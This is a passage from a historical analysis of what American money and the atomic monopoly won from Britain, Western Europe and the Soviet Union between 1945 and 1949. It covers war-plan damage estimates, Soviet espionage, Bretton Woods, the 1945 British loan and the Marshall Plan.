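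These requirements deserve some scepticism, since planners have an obvious interest in asking for a lot. They are based on guesses about losses and accuracy, and on two bombs dropped on a country whose air defences had nearly collapsed. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, calls such targets arbitrary, whatever their size.

A later study asked what the bombs would achieve, which is a better question. In May 1949 a committee of six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, examined the current war plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The plan, called TROJAN, involved attacks on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days, with 133 atomic bombs according to Rosenberg's research. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated that the attacks would:

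- cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently
- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure 4 million more
- cause a severe shortage of fuel, especially for aircraft

They did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose control of the population, and they thought most people would become more willing to fight. They also thought the attacks would not seriously hinder the first Soviet advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though the armies would weaken later as their fuel and equipment ran out.

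All of this assumed that every bomb reached its target, because the Joint Chiefs had left the chances of delivery to a separate study. If only 48 per cent got through, as the air planners had assumed in 1945, the damage to industry might have been closer to 15 or 20 per cent.

Harmon and colleagues nevertheless called the atomic bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war economy, and wanted as many bombs as possible ready for early use. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the report but added the fair caveat that nobody could firmly predict how the Soviet people would react.

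Still, the main conclusion is believable. An Air Force general led the committee, and his service had the most to gain from a finding that bombing would be decisive. The Soviet Union had also just fought on through a war that killed many times more than 2.7 million of its people, so there was little reason to assume that a catastrophic loss of 2.7 million would make it stop fighting.

An atomic attack in 1949 could therefore have severely damaged the Soviet Union but could not have stopped its army from reaching the Atlantic. Whether fear of such an attack affected Soviet policy is a separate question.

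### How long the monopoly lasted

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted about four years and six weeks.

The United States detected the Soviet test that ended its atomic monopoly by sampling the air. The air force had fitted some weather aircraft with filters that trapped radioactive dust, and on 3 September 1949 one of these aircraft picked up a high reading east of Kamchatka. A laboratory in California found that the isotopes in the dust had all formed at the same time, which meant they came from a bomb, and worked out the date of the explosion. Truman announced the news on 23 September.

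Forecasts of the date had varied widely:

| Forecaster | When | Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant | 1944 | Within three or four years | One or two years too early |
| Leslie Groves | 1945 | In about 20 years | About 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | In about five years | One or two years too late |
| CIA | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | Up to four years too late |

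The physicists Bethe and Seitz based their estimate on how long the work itself should take. Everyone had known since Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, which was the hardest thing to discover. They expected any of several determined countries to repeat the American work.

Groves had a lower opinion of Soviet industry and believed he could keep uranium out of Soviet hands. He knew more than almost anyone about what it took to build a bomb, but his forecast was by far the worst of the four. Perhaps he had seen so many things nearly go wrong that he found it hard to imagine anyone else succeeding.

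The CIA's mistake was the most embarrassing. On 20 September 1949, the agency issued an estimate that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and Lilienthal discussed the explosion with Truman on the day the estimate came out.

Some of the disagreement arose because forecasters were predicting different events. Certain American planners thought that the Soviet Union would need eight to fifteen years to have atomic weapons in quantity. They were right if "quantity" means about 200 bombs, which the Soviet Union had around 1955, ten years after Hiroshima. Their forecast looks far too slow only when it is compared with the Soviet test of 1949.

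### How much time did the spies save?

Three people at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union secret information during the war. Loeber considers the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs the most damaging, followed by Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived as a teenager. David Greenglass, a machinist, understood little of what he saw.

In February 1945 Fuchs handed over the basic design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to start a chain reaction. He also explained why the simpler method, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another, would fail with plutonium. This saved Soviet scientists from trying an approach that Los Alamos had worked on for months before abandoning it. In June he added a sketch with dimensions. Hall supplied much of the same information independently, which was useful because Soviet intelligence worried that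 the Americans might be feeding it false data.

Loeber says espionage is generally believed to have saved the Soviet Union three to five years, but admits that nobody knows for sure. By that estimate, the first Soviet test would have come between 1952 and 1954 without the spies. The historian David Holloway, who studied the Soviet project in detail, thought it could have succeeded without them by 1951 or 1952.

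The lower estimate is more convincing because a bomb needs both a design and several kilograms of plutonium, and whichever takes longer determines when it can be tested. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium started in June 1948, and the first Soviet bomb test followed fourteen months later. Even with a perfect design in 1945, Soviet scientists could not have tested a bomb much before 1949.

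The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb in 1949 and its own lighter, more powerful design in September 1951, which suggests that espionage saved about two years. The saving could be smaller, since work on the copy took time away from the Soviet design, or larger, since Soviet scientists learned from building the copy. Fuchs had also passed on information about separating uranium, so espionage helped with the materials too, though less directly.

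Without Soviet spies, the American atomic monopoly would probably have lasted about six or seven years instead of four. By the summer of 1951 the United States would have had more than 400 bombs, while the Soviet Union still had none.

### Why controlling uranium did not work

Groves relied on control of uranium as well as secrecy. In 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium around the world. The Belgian government agreed to sell them the output of the richest known mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. By the end of 1945 the Trust's members controlled about 97 per cent of the uranium from the countries then producing it.

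This 97 per cent share was larger than the United States had of any other resource in 1945, but it gained the country little time. The figure covered existing production, mostly from rich ores. Uranium is quite common in the earth's crust, and few people had looked for it before the war because it had few uses. The Trust could buy up the known supply but could not stop Soviet geologists from finding more.

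Soviet troops also occupied some of the places that had uranium. In Germany in 1945 they found around 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, reportedly said that it saved about a year. The Soviet Union gained access to old mining districts in Saxony and at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. By about 1950 the mines in East Germany were supplying more than half of its uranium.

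Much of this ore was poor compared with ore from the Congo, and a private company might have judged it too expensive to mine. The Soviet government was willing to pay almost any price, and it used prisoners and conscripted workers for some of the labour.

A rival may need only a small share of the world's uranium to build a first bomb. The first Soviet plutonium reactor held about 150 tonnes of uranium. To prevent a Soviet bomb by controlling uranium, the Trust would have had to keep the Soviet Union below that amount permanently. It could not do so once Soviet troops were in Saxony.

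### After the monopoly

The Soviet test ended the monopoly but not the American lead. In mid-1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five, so American officials started to worry about a later date. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950 excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's “Bludgeon”*, estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs in 1954. It treated that point as critical because, if half the bombs reached their targets, 100 would hit the United States and seriously damage it.

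By then the United States had 1,703 nuclear weapons, still far more than the Soviet Union. But once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities too, the size of that lead mattered much less than it had in 1950.

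## What did American money win from Britain and Western Europe?

American money won British consent to a monetary fund that mostly followed American plans. It also won a British promise to make the pound convertible, but convertibility lasted only five weeks in 1947. Washington got much less of what it wanted on tariffs and on the political organization of Western Europe, even though it was offering far more money by then.

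### Two plans for the world's currencies

The bargaining began long before the Bretton Woods conference. In 1942 a British official sent Washington a paper by Keynes, stressing in a letter that only British experts had discussed it. Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury's chief economist, had his own plan, and both governments published their plans in April 1943.

Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union, a bank for central banks that needed no money to start with. If Britain bought 100 million dollars more from the United States than it sold there, the Union would debit Britain's account and credit the American one, in a new unit called bancor. Each country could overdraw up to a quota, which Keynes suggested setting at 75 per cent of its average yearly exports and imports before the war. The Americans could spend their bancor abroad but could not demand gold for it, so any country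 with a surplus would automatically lend to the countries with deficits.

Before White's Stabilization Fund could supply any currency, its members would together have to pay in at least 5 billion dollars of gold, currency and securities. A country short of dollars could then buy some from the Fund with its own currency. If the Fund ran low on dollars, it could ask to borrow more, but no member would have to lend beyond its subscription.

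Riddle's *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization* (1943) compares the two plans in detail. The World Gold Council's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944) gives the quotas finally agreed. Each member got 250 votes plus one for every 100,000 dollars of its quota (*The Governance*, 2024).

| | Keynes plan | White plan | Agreement of 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
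| Total quotas | About $30 billion | At least $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Most the United States had to provide | Nearly $26 billion | Its quota, perhaps $2 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Charge on countries with large surpluses | 1 to 2% a year | None | None |
| American votes | 14% | No more than 20% | 28% |
| British votes | 16% | Not fixed | 13% |
| Votes of Britain, the dominions and India | 35% (whole empire) | Not fixed | 25% |

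White clearly won on the size of the fund. The final figure of 8.8 billion dollars was only about a sixth of the way from White's 5 billion to Keynes's 30 billion, and the largest sum the Americans might have to provide hardly changed. The compromise may have owed something to Canada, whose experts suggested a fund of 8 billion in July 1943. British and American experts settled on the same figure the following spring, and the conference then raised it.

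The 26 billion was a theoretical limit, as Riddle pointed out. Keynes would normally have let a country add no more than a quarter of its quota to its overdraft each year, so other countries could have borrowed about 6.5 billion dollars a year from the Americans. Washington provided nearly that much after the war, with 11.5 billion in loans and aid in the two years to June 1947. But under Keynes's plan the borrowers would have decided when to draw, and Congress could not have attached terms to each loan. By rejecting the plan, the Americans kept the power to refuse loans, which gave them much of their later leverage.

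Keynes wanted countries with large surpluses to help correct them. They would have to discuss remedies such as lower tariffs, but could reject the advice. They would also pay a charge on large credit balances. The Spectator (1944), a British weekly, called this charge the revolutionary feature of the plan. Riddle found it hard to imagine the United States agreeing to pay it.

The charge was a much smaller commitment than the open-ended lending. With a quota of 4.2 billion dollars and a credit balance of 5 billion, the United States would have paid about 70 million a year.

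The British got a "scarce currency" clause instead. If demand for dollars seriously threatened the Fund's ability to supply them, the Fund had to declare the dollar scarce, and members could then restrict payments in dollars. On paper this was a serious concession by the United States, the likely creditor, but the Fund never invoked the clause, even during the dollar shortage of 1947.

### Who would control the Fund?

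The method of setting quotas affected voting power as well as borrowing. Keynes proposed using prewar trade, which favoured Britain, while White's formula included gold and national income, which favoured the United States. *The Governance* recounts that White also had the economist Raymond Mikesell design a formula to give the Americans about 2.9 billion dollars and Britain about half as much. The final British quota was 1.3 billion dollars, or 47 per cent of the American one.

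With 28 per cent of the votes, the United States could block any decision that needed a four-fifths majority, including a change in quotas. White's own cap of 20 per cent would have left it just short of a blocking vote. Britain could block such decisions only with help, most obviously from the dominions and India. But it could by itself veto a uniform change in the gold value of all currencies, because that needed the consent of every member with at least a tenth of the quotas.

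The Americans also got the Fund's head office, which had to be in the country with the largest quota. When the Soviet Union stayed out, the American share of votes in the Fund rose to about 32 per cent. The United States then had more than 40 per cent of World Bank subscriptions, according to the Center for Financial Stability's *A World Bank for the Axis, too* (2013).

Britain won more on national freedom of action. The economic historian Michael Bordo, in a 1993 survey of the Bretton Woods system, lists several gains:

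- **Exchange rates:** a member could change its rate by up to 10 per cent without the Fund objecting. For larger changes needed to correct a fundamental imbalance, the Fund could not object because of the member's domestic social or political policies.
- **Capital controls:** governments could restrict the movement of savings and investments across their borders.
- **Transition:** members could keep their wartime exchange controls for several years.
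- **Old debts:** Britain did not have to make its wartime sterling balances convertible.

Bordo thinks that American concerns predominated in the end, but cites the economic historian Barry Eichengreen's view that the British obtained a remarkable number of concessions. Both can be right, because the Americans won mostly on funding and voting rights.

### Did the experts already agree?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives less weight to American wealth. In his account, which Bordo summarises, British and American specialists had similar views about the failures of the interwar years, respected Keynes and worked at some distance from immediate politics. This let them reach an agreement that their governments might not have reached without them.

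The Spectator (1943) judged that the resemblances between the British and American monetary plans were "enormously greater than their differences". Frieden (2019) explains why in *The Political Economy of the Bretton Woods Agreements*. Under the old gold standard, a country with payments trouble might let wages and prices fall by 25 per cent or more in a couple of years. By the 1940s neither government thought voters and trade unions would accept this, and both wanted stable exchange rates without such falls.

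Some of these shared beliefs were probably wrong, though they could still have helped the two sides agree. Bordo cites later research suggesting that most devaluations of the 1930s did less harm to other countries than Keynes and White supposed.

Ikenberry's explanation works best for the Fund's existence and general rules. It does little to explain why the Americans' maximum contribution was 2.75 billion dollars rather than 26 billion, since the experts disagreed about that amount. *Why White, Not Keynes* (Boughton 2002) attributes the result to both American economic strength and White's own convictions. White was more committed than Keynes to a system open to all countries, and put more weight on monetary discipline. A different American negotiator with the same money behind him might have negotiated a somewhat different fund.

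Gold probably helped the United States less than the size of its stock would suggest. It made the dollar a credible anchor, and Monnet (2026), in *Persistence in a Changing World*, notes that only the United States had to convert its currency into gold for foreign central banks. But Monnet also finds that the Bretton Woods conference left gold's role ill-defined and did not require other countries to hold any. Existing American claims on other countries can't have helped much either, since the United States owed the rest of the world roughly as much as it was owed. The British mainly needed to buy future American output on credit, and a fund without dollars would have been of little use to them.

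### The loan of 1945

Britain had already promised in its 1942 Lend-Lease agreement with the United States to accept convertibility eventually. In return, according to Bordo, the Americans offered generous Lend-Lease terms and help with postwar recovery. When the war ended, Britain had still not ratified Bretton Woods, and most of the help had not arrived.

In August 1945 the Truman administration stopped Lend-Lease. Britain still needed American food and raw materials, but its exports were far too small to pay for them. The British Treasury expected deficits of about 5 billion dollars over the next few years, twice Britain's reserves.

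Keynes, Britain's chief negotiator, had already described the choices in a paper for ministers that spring. Britain could manage without American help, but he thought this option was dreadful and called it "Starvation Corner". It meant tighter rationing and trade confined largely to countries that would accept pounds. "Temptation" was a large American loan with commercial conditions. "Justice" was American money on easy terms, in recognition of what Britain had spent before Lend-Lease began.

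Keynes went to Washington in September hoping for about 5 billion dollars as a gift, or at least without interest. The Americans would not consider a gift. The US State Department's *United States Draft Memorandum of Understanding on Financial Matters* set out the purposes of the credit and left the amount blank. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, favoured 3.5 billion, while William Clayton of the State Department was willing to lend 4 billion. Truman settled on 3.75 billion.

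The agreement of 6 December 1945 gave Britain a credit of 3.75 billion dollars at 2 per cent interest, repayable in 50 annual instalments. Repayment would start after five years, according to a newspaper report from that day, Papers Past's *Huge Sum Granted*. Equal instalments come to about 119 million dollars a year. If the American government could borrow long-term at 2.5 per cent, those repayments were worth roughly 3 billion dollars in 1945, so about a fifth of the loan was in effect a gift.

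The loan was worth about 1.7 per cent of annual American GDP and roughly 9 per cent of Britain's. Canada, with a far smaller economy than either, lent Britain well over 1 billion dollars on similar terms. This improved Britain's position but could not replace an American loan three times as large.

In return, Britain agreed to ratify Bretton Woods and support American proposals for an International Trade Organization, according to a document in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRASER archive. It also promised to make current earnings of sterling convertible within a year after the agreement took effect. The Americans did not want their dollars to go to Britain's wartime creditors, so Britain had to settle older debts from other resources.

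The United States had good reason to pay for British ratification of Bretton Woods. The Fund could not begin until governments with 65 per cent of the quotas had signed, and signatures were due by the end of 1945. Countries other than the Soviet Union, Britain, the dominions and India held only about 60 per cent. Parliament approved Bretton Woods and the loan together in mid-December.

Of the three negotiations, this one passes the leverage test most clearly. The Americans wanted Britain to ratify the Bretton Woods agreements and end exchange controls early. Britain had poor alternatives to the loan, and its position changed when the money was on offer. At Bretton Woods, it had won the right to wait until five years after the Fund opened before consulting it about any remaining controls. The Fund opened in March 1947, which would have put the deadline in March 1952, but the loan brought it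 forward to July 1947.

Even so, the British had some success in delaying convertibility. They first offered to free the sterling area's current earnings by the end of 1946, provided the aid was large enough. An American committee decided on 8 November to insist on 30 June 1946 and to include all countries, according to US State Department records. Near the end of the talks, the British tried and failed to get back the full transition period they had won at Bretton Woods. But the final agreement counted the year allowed before convertibility from when Congress approved the money. Congress took until July 1946, so the pound became convertible later than either side had first proposed.

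American leverage came mainly from new dollars. Gold could not have replaced them, because a lender needs something to sell, and Britain wanted American wheat, tobacco and machinery. Washington could also cite its old Lend-Lease claims, but it cancelled most of them without getting repayment or convertibility in exchange. Ending current deliveries put far more pressure on Britain than demanding payment for tanks already lost in battle could have.

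American negotiators could also truthfully say that Congress might reject a more generous loan. The Senate approved the agreed loan by only 46 votes to 34. Keynes likewise told the House of Lords, in defending the agreement, that Congress and the American people had "never accepted any literal principle of equal sacrifice" (quoted in the UK government's *What's the Context*, 2020).

### Imperial preference

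British concessions on trade were much vaguer. Under the 1932 Ottawa agreements, Britain and other parts of the empire charged lower tariffs on one another's goods than on foreign ones. American officials had wanted to end this "imperial preference" since well before the loan talks, because it disadvantaged American exporters in markets such as Canada and Australia.

The British refused to abolish imperial preference as a condition of the loan. They agreed only to negotiate over it, and would reduce it only if the Americans cut their own high tariffs. This was a strong position, since Congress had given the administration limited authority to cut tariffs and might have objected to large cuts for wool or other farm goods.

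At the Geneva negotiations in 1947, the British reduced some preferences but kept most of them. The resulting General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade stopped members from creating new preferences or widening existing ones but let the old ones continue. Congress never approved the International Trade Organization that Britain had promised to support.

With the same loan, the United States won early convertibility but not the end of imperial preference. The difference helps Ikenberry's case. Experts on both sides wanted convertible currencies eventually and disagreed mainly about timing, but the two countries disagreed on principle about preference, which had strong supporters in both British parties. The United States seems to have been better able to use money to speed up a change Britain already accepted than to make Britain give up something it valued.

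### Five weeks of convertibility

The pound became convertible on 15 July 1947. Argentina, for example, could now exchange newly earned pounds for dollars and buy American tractors. Dollars were short almost everywhere, so many governments did much the same.

The promise covered only current earnings, so wartime balances were supposed to stay blocked. In practice the two were hard to tell apart. Riddle had warned in 1943 that apparently ordinary trade payments could turn out to be capital transfers, and that controlling such transfers might mean policing every transaction.

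Convertibility made the drain on the loan much worse, but the drain was already severe before July. American prices had risen, so the loan bought less than planned, and Britain was spending dollars to feed its occupation zone in Germany. A fuel shortage the previous winter had also closed factories and cut exports.

On 20 August the British government, with American consent, suspended convertibility. Only about 400 million dollars of the loan remained, though the loan was supposed to last until the end of 1951. The American government froze the remaining money for a few months and then released it.

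Britain did not make the pound convertible again for foreigners' current earnings until December 1958, more than eleven years later. The Americans had used their leverage to set a date, but their loan was too small for Britain to keep to it.

### The Marshall Plan in proportion

By then the American government was preparing a larger programme. The sixteen European governments that took part initially estimated their needs at about 29 billion dollars. American officials thought this absurdly high and made them reduce it, and Truman asked Congress for 17 billion. Aid from 1948 to 1951 came to 13 billion. Britain received the most, about 3.2 billion, followed by France with 2.7 billion.

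Swaminomics' *Marshall Plan*, a newspaper columnist's account, puts total American aid at an average of 1.5 per cent of American GNP in these years, with a peak of 3.07 per cent in 1948. That probably includes aid outside the Marshall Plan, since the plan's 13 billion dollars was only a little over 1 per cent of American output over the period. Economists usually put the aid at about 2.5 per cent of the recipients' national income.

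Aid as a share of the recipients' output depends heavily on how that output is measured. At purchasing power parity, Western Europe produced nearly as much as the United States in 1950, so the aid was also only slightly over 1 per cent of its output. At market exchange rates, European output was worth roughly half as much, so the share was about twice as large. The market-rate figure is more useful here because Europeans needed the dollars for imports.

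Even aid worth 2.5 per cent of national income looks too small to explain Western Europe's recovery. Suppose a country receives that much each year and invests a third of the aid, and each dollar invested adds 30 cents to annual output. The aid would then raise its annual growth rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, and Western Europe was growing many times faster than that.

This arithmetic leaves out the wider damage that shortages of coal and other essentials did to production. But these shortages were worst in 1946 and 1947, and coal and transport had improved by the time Marshall aid began to arrive.

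### Did the conditions matter more than the money?

J. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argued in 1993 that the conditions attached to Marshall Plan aid mattered more than the amount. They called the plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, comparing it with later loans that required governments to reform their economies. In their view, the aid encouraged governments to balance their budgets, control inflation and move back towards markets. Without it, they thought, Western Europe could have kept many wartime controls and grown more slowly, as Argentina did.

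Countries receiving aid signed agreements to stabilise their currencies and reduce trade barriers. Washington also had some control over money inside each country. When it gave France a shipment of wheat, the French government sold the wheat to millers and put the francs into a special account. France could spend most of these "counterpart funds" only with American approval.

The Americans used this control in France in 1948, when they held back counterpart funds to press for tighter budgets. The French government had good reason to listen because it had expensive investment plans. But French officials who already wanted lower inflation could use American pressure as an excuse for unpopular measures, so it is hard to say how much of the change was a concession.

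The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Italy's main monetary squeeze came in 1947, before the Marshall Plan started. The West German currency reform of June 1948 was more dramatic than anything the conditions achieved in France, but the Americans and their allies were occupying western Germany and could impose it directly. Britain used much of its counterpart money to pay off government debt and nationalised several industries while receiving more aid than any other country.

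The economic historian Alan Milward rejected much of the traditional story in 1984. In Crafts's (2011) summary, Milward argued that Marshall aid had small direct effects on growth and that the United States could not rebuild Europe to its own design. Production had also recovered strongly before the Marshall Plan began. By late 1947 it was above its prewar level in Britain and not far below it in France, though western Germany was still far behind.

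Milward thought that the dollar crisis of 1947 came partly from the recovery itself, because countries were importing so much equipment. If so, they could have invested less and grown more slowly. That would have been uncomfortable but much better than starvation, so they had some room to refuse American demands.

Europe had been receiving large American loans and relief since 1945, so the early recovery does not show that American money was unnecessary. Without new money in 1948, governments would have had to cut imports when their reserves were already low. The best case for the Marshall Plan is that it let the recovery continue without such cuts, and that its conditions helped ministers who already wanted to stabilise their economies. DeLong and Eichengreen are right that the aid was too small to rebuild Europe by itself, but its conditions seem to have had less effect than they suggest.

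The United States' larger political aim was European integration, including a customs union and a strong common authority to plan recovery. It got the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, in which governments kept their vetoes. Britain led the resistance to integration despite being the largest recipient of American money, which suggests that the money did not buy political concessions in proportion to its amount.

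Congress again funded the aid with new dollars, so the Treasury did not need to send any of its gold to Europe. Congress paid for American goods, and most of the aid was a gift, which left few new debts to collect.

### Invited by the Europeans?

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad argued in 1986 that the United States had become an "empire by invitation" in Western Europe. European governments often wanted more American involvement than Washington was ready to give. For example, when Secretary of State George Marshall suggested in June 1947 that Europeans draw up a recovery programme, the British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, began organising a response with France within days.

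The governments' first request, for 29 billion dollars, also supports Lundestad. It was more than twice what they eventually received, so it is hard to describe them as reluctant clients.

But a government that issues an invitation may have few alternatives, and may speak for only part of its country. The large Communist parties in France and Italy, which had left government shortly before Marshall's speech, opposed the plan. The governments that accepted American help also disagreed with some of its terms. Lundestad's argument therefore better explains why the Americans were so involved in Europe than what they got in return.

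American money counts as leverage only where it won a concession that a government would not otherwise have made. The evidence for that is much stronger for Britain's ratification of Bretton Woods and the date set for sterling convertibility than for most of the Marshall Plan. Western European governments wanted food, fuel and stable currencies, so Washington did not have to force them to pursue recovery, although American money clearly helped them do it.

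### When weakness helped the debtor

The loan agreement already contained one concession to British weakness. Britain could ask the Americans to waive a year's interest if its foreign earnings fell below a level set by a formula in the official text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1946).

The failure of convertibility gave Britain a stronger argument. If the United States had insisted that Britain keep its promise, British reserves would soon have run out, and a bankrupt Britain could not have bought American goods or helped to organise European recovery. American officials accepted the suspension, and less than a year later began giving Britain aid that it mostly did not have to repay.

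The same crisis helped the British in the Geneva trade talks. Their refusal to give up imperial preference frustrated Clayton so much that he wanted to break off negotiations with them, but his superiors accepted a limited agreement because a public quarrel with Britain would have damaged their plans for Europe.

A borrower can get a better deal in this way even if it needs the money as badly as before. In the earlier bargaining example, the lender got 60 and the borrower 40. If the lender now fears that the borrower's collapse would hurt it too, the lender's outside option might fall from 40 to 20. An even split of the gain would then leave each side with 50.

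Between 1945 and 1948, American leaders became more worried about Western Europe's economic and political future, while Britain remained no less short of dollars. They moved from lending at interest to giving most of the aid away. They also became more tolerant of discrimination against American exports. In the 1945 loan talks, Washington had demanded an early end to such discrimination. In 1950 it put 350 million dollars into the European Payments Union, which made it easier for Western European countries to trade with one another while they kept restrictions on dollar goods.

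Weakness alone was not enough to get these terms. Argentina had lost a larger share of its gold than Britain or France, but it received no Marshall aid. American leaders did not think their own security depended on its recovery.

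## What did American money and the bomb win from the Soviet Union?

Between 1945 and 1949 American money won no important concession from the Soviet Union, and there is little evidence that the atomic bomb won one either. The bomb probably made Soviet leaders more cautious about war, but it also seems to have made them harder to negotiate with.

### Six billion dollars

Soviet leaders wanted American credit well before the war ended. In January 1944 the trade commissar, Anastas Mikoyan, pressed the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, to say how large a first loan would be, according to *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State*. Harriman had no instructions, but earlier that month he had suggested to the State Department an initial 500 million dollars at 2 to 3 per cent interest.

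A year later Molotov asked for twelve times as much, 6 billion dollars over 30 years at 2.5 per cent, Stettinius reported in *The Secretary of State to the President*. Molotov presented this partly as a favour to American industry, which would need orders once the war ended. If Soviet output was about a quarter of American output, the loan was worth roughly a tenth of Soviet output, so the request was not wildly out of proportion to what Britain later received. Repaying it in equal instalments would have cost about 287 million dollars a year, around two and a half times the value of annual Soviet gold production.

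Harriman attributed the odd terms to the Soviet way of bargaining, which was to ask for "twice as much for half the price" and give way bit by bit. He still wanted to lend because he thought a better standard of living would make the Russians more tolerant, but he wanted them to understand that American help would depend on their behaviour abroad.

Washington never settled on a loan offer to the Soviet Union. The Treasury was considering 6 billion or even 10 billion dollars at about 2 per cent interest, according to US State Department papers. Other officials preferred 500 million from the Export-Import Bank, with perhaps 1 billion eventually, because they doubted that Congress would approve a special loan.

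Within days of Germany's surrender in May 1945, American officials stopped Lend-Lease shipments to the Soviet Union so abruptly that some ships turned back. Truman soon reversed part of the order, and supplies for the coming Soviet war with Japan continued. Stalin told Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, that if the Americans had meant the stoppage to soften up the Russians, they had made a fundamental mistake.

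Soon afterwards, Stalin gave way in a dispute over voting at the United Nations and let a few non-Communists into the Polish government. But Hopkins had not offered more supplies in return, and the new Polish ministers had little power, so this is weak evidence that the cut worked. An agreement of 15 October later let the Soviet government take, on credit, goods it had already ordered. The State Department's *Conclusion of wartime assistance from the United States to the Soviet Union* covers this agreement.

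In August 1945 Moscow tried again, asking the Export-Import Bank for $1 billion. It received no reply for almost six months. American officials later said they mislaid the request while moving files between agencies, which many historians have found hard to believe.

The State Department's reply of 21 February 1946, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé of the Soviet Union (Orekhov)*, made the loan part of a general settlement. Washington also wanted to discuss compensation for American citizens, free navigation on international rivers, copyright, civil aviation and the Lend-Lease account. The most ambitious item was a joint policy for helping the liberated countries and Germany's former allies to solve their economic problems "by democratic means". Moscow agreed to discuss only some of these subjects, and the two governments never began serious talks about the loan.

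A billion-dollar loan was small for what it was supposed to win. Soviet officials put wartime destruction at 679 billion roubles, or about 128 billion dollars at the official exchange rate. That figure is probably inflated, but a billion dollars was still only around 2 per cent of one year's Soviet output. Washington never offered the 6 or 10 billion that the Treasury had in mind, so nobody can say what a loan of that size would have won.

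### Why Moscow could refuse

The Soviet Union badly needed foreign equipment but could survive without it. Its factories made most of what the country used. It took machinery from Germany and goods from Eastern Europe, and it had about $1.5 billion in gold that it had hardly spent.

Keynes had called the prospect of Britain doing without American money "Starvation Corner", and no elected British government wanted that. Stalin's government was willing to do without the money even if its people suffered far worse. By most estimates, at least a million Soviet citizens died in the famine of 1946 and 1947, while the state went on exporting some grain.

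The economy recovered, and the Soviet army stayed in Eastern Europe. The political scientist Avey (2019), in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, reports that the Soviets kept 30 to 35 divisions there. The political concessions Washington wanted mostly concerned places where those troops already were, so Stalin did not need American consent to keep what he had.

Stalin seems to have cared more about controlling Germany's future and the countries on his western border than about anything an American loan could buy. Molotov said in 1948 that if the Soviet Union lost in Germany, it would have lost the war.

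The same reasoning applied to the Bretton Woods institutions. Soviet delegates had obtained a quota of 1.2 billion dollars in the Monetary Fund, nearly as large as Britain's, but their government let the deadline for joining pass at the end of 1945. Members had to report gold reserves and other statistics that Moscow kept secret. The Foreign Ministry added in a paper that December that, with no American credit on offer, joining might look like a sign of weakness. In its note of February 1946, Washington invited Soviet observers to the first meetings and proposed to reopen membership on the original terms, but the Soviet Union still did not join.

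Stalin took the Marshall Plan more seriously at first. He sent Molotov to Paris with a large delegation in the summer of 1947 and considered letting the Eastern European governments take part. Within days he changed his mind and made the Poles and Czechoslovaks, who were interested, stay away. Soviet diplomats had concluded that the plan would bring western Germany into a bloc against the Soviet Union. Molotov gave the same explanation on 8 July.

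They were at least partly right, since American officials thought European recovery required a working German economy. Money for Western Europe therefore made the Soviet government less cooperative. That autumn Stalin told the French and Italian Communists, whom he had kept in coalition governments, to obstruct the plan.

### The bomb at the conference table

Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. According to Avey, Stalin privately saw this as Truman "trying to exert pressure, to dominate". Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to run a crash programme for a Soviet bomb.

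One of Stalin's first decisions after Hiroshima looks like a retreat. On 16 August he asked Truman for an occupation zone in northern Japan. Truman refused, and on 27 August the Soviet military banned its ships and aircraft from going towards Hokkaido, to avoid conflict with the allies. The bomb may have influenced Stalin, but he had good reason to stay away in any case, because the US Navy controlled the surrounding seas and American troops were about to land in Japan.

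The foreign ministers met in London that September. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria before he would recognise them. Molotov wanted the existing governments recognised, a share in the control of Japan and a trusteeship over part of Libya. Byrnes had expected the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position, but he made no threat beyond a joke to Molotov about pulling an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket.

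Molotov gave up nothing important, and the meeting ended without an agreement. The historian Holloway argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin was deliberately stubborn because he feared that compromise would invite more pressure. But Soviet troops occupied both Balkan countries, and Molotov would probably have resisted American demands there even if the bomb had not existed. The ministers also quarrelled about whether France and China should help draft the Balkan treaties.

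Stalin's words support Holloway's view. On 9 December he wrote to Molotov and three other colleagues favouring a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". A week later the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow, where Byrnes made most of the concessions. He agreed to recognise the Romanian and Bulgarian governments if each added two opposition politicians, though these politicians would have little influence. The Soviet Union got a seat on an advisory council in Japan, but the Americans kept the real authority there.

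Molotov also agreed to support a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but insisted that it answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No one made threats in Moscow. Byrnes wanted an agreement because the London talks had failed, and that explains the outcome better than the bomb does.

### Iran in 1946

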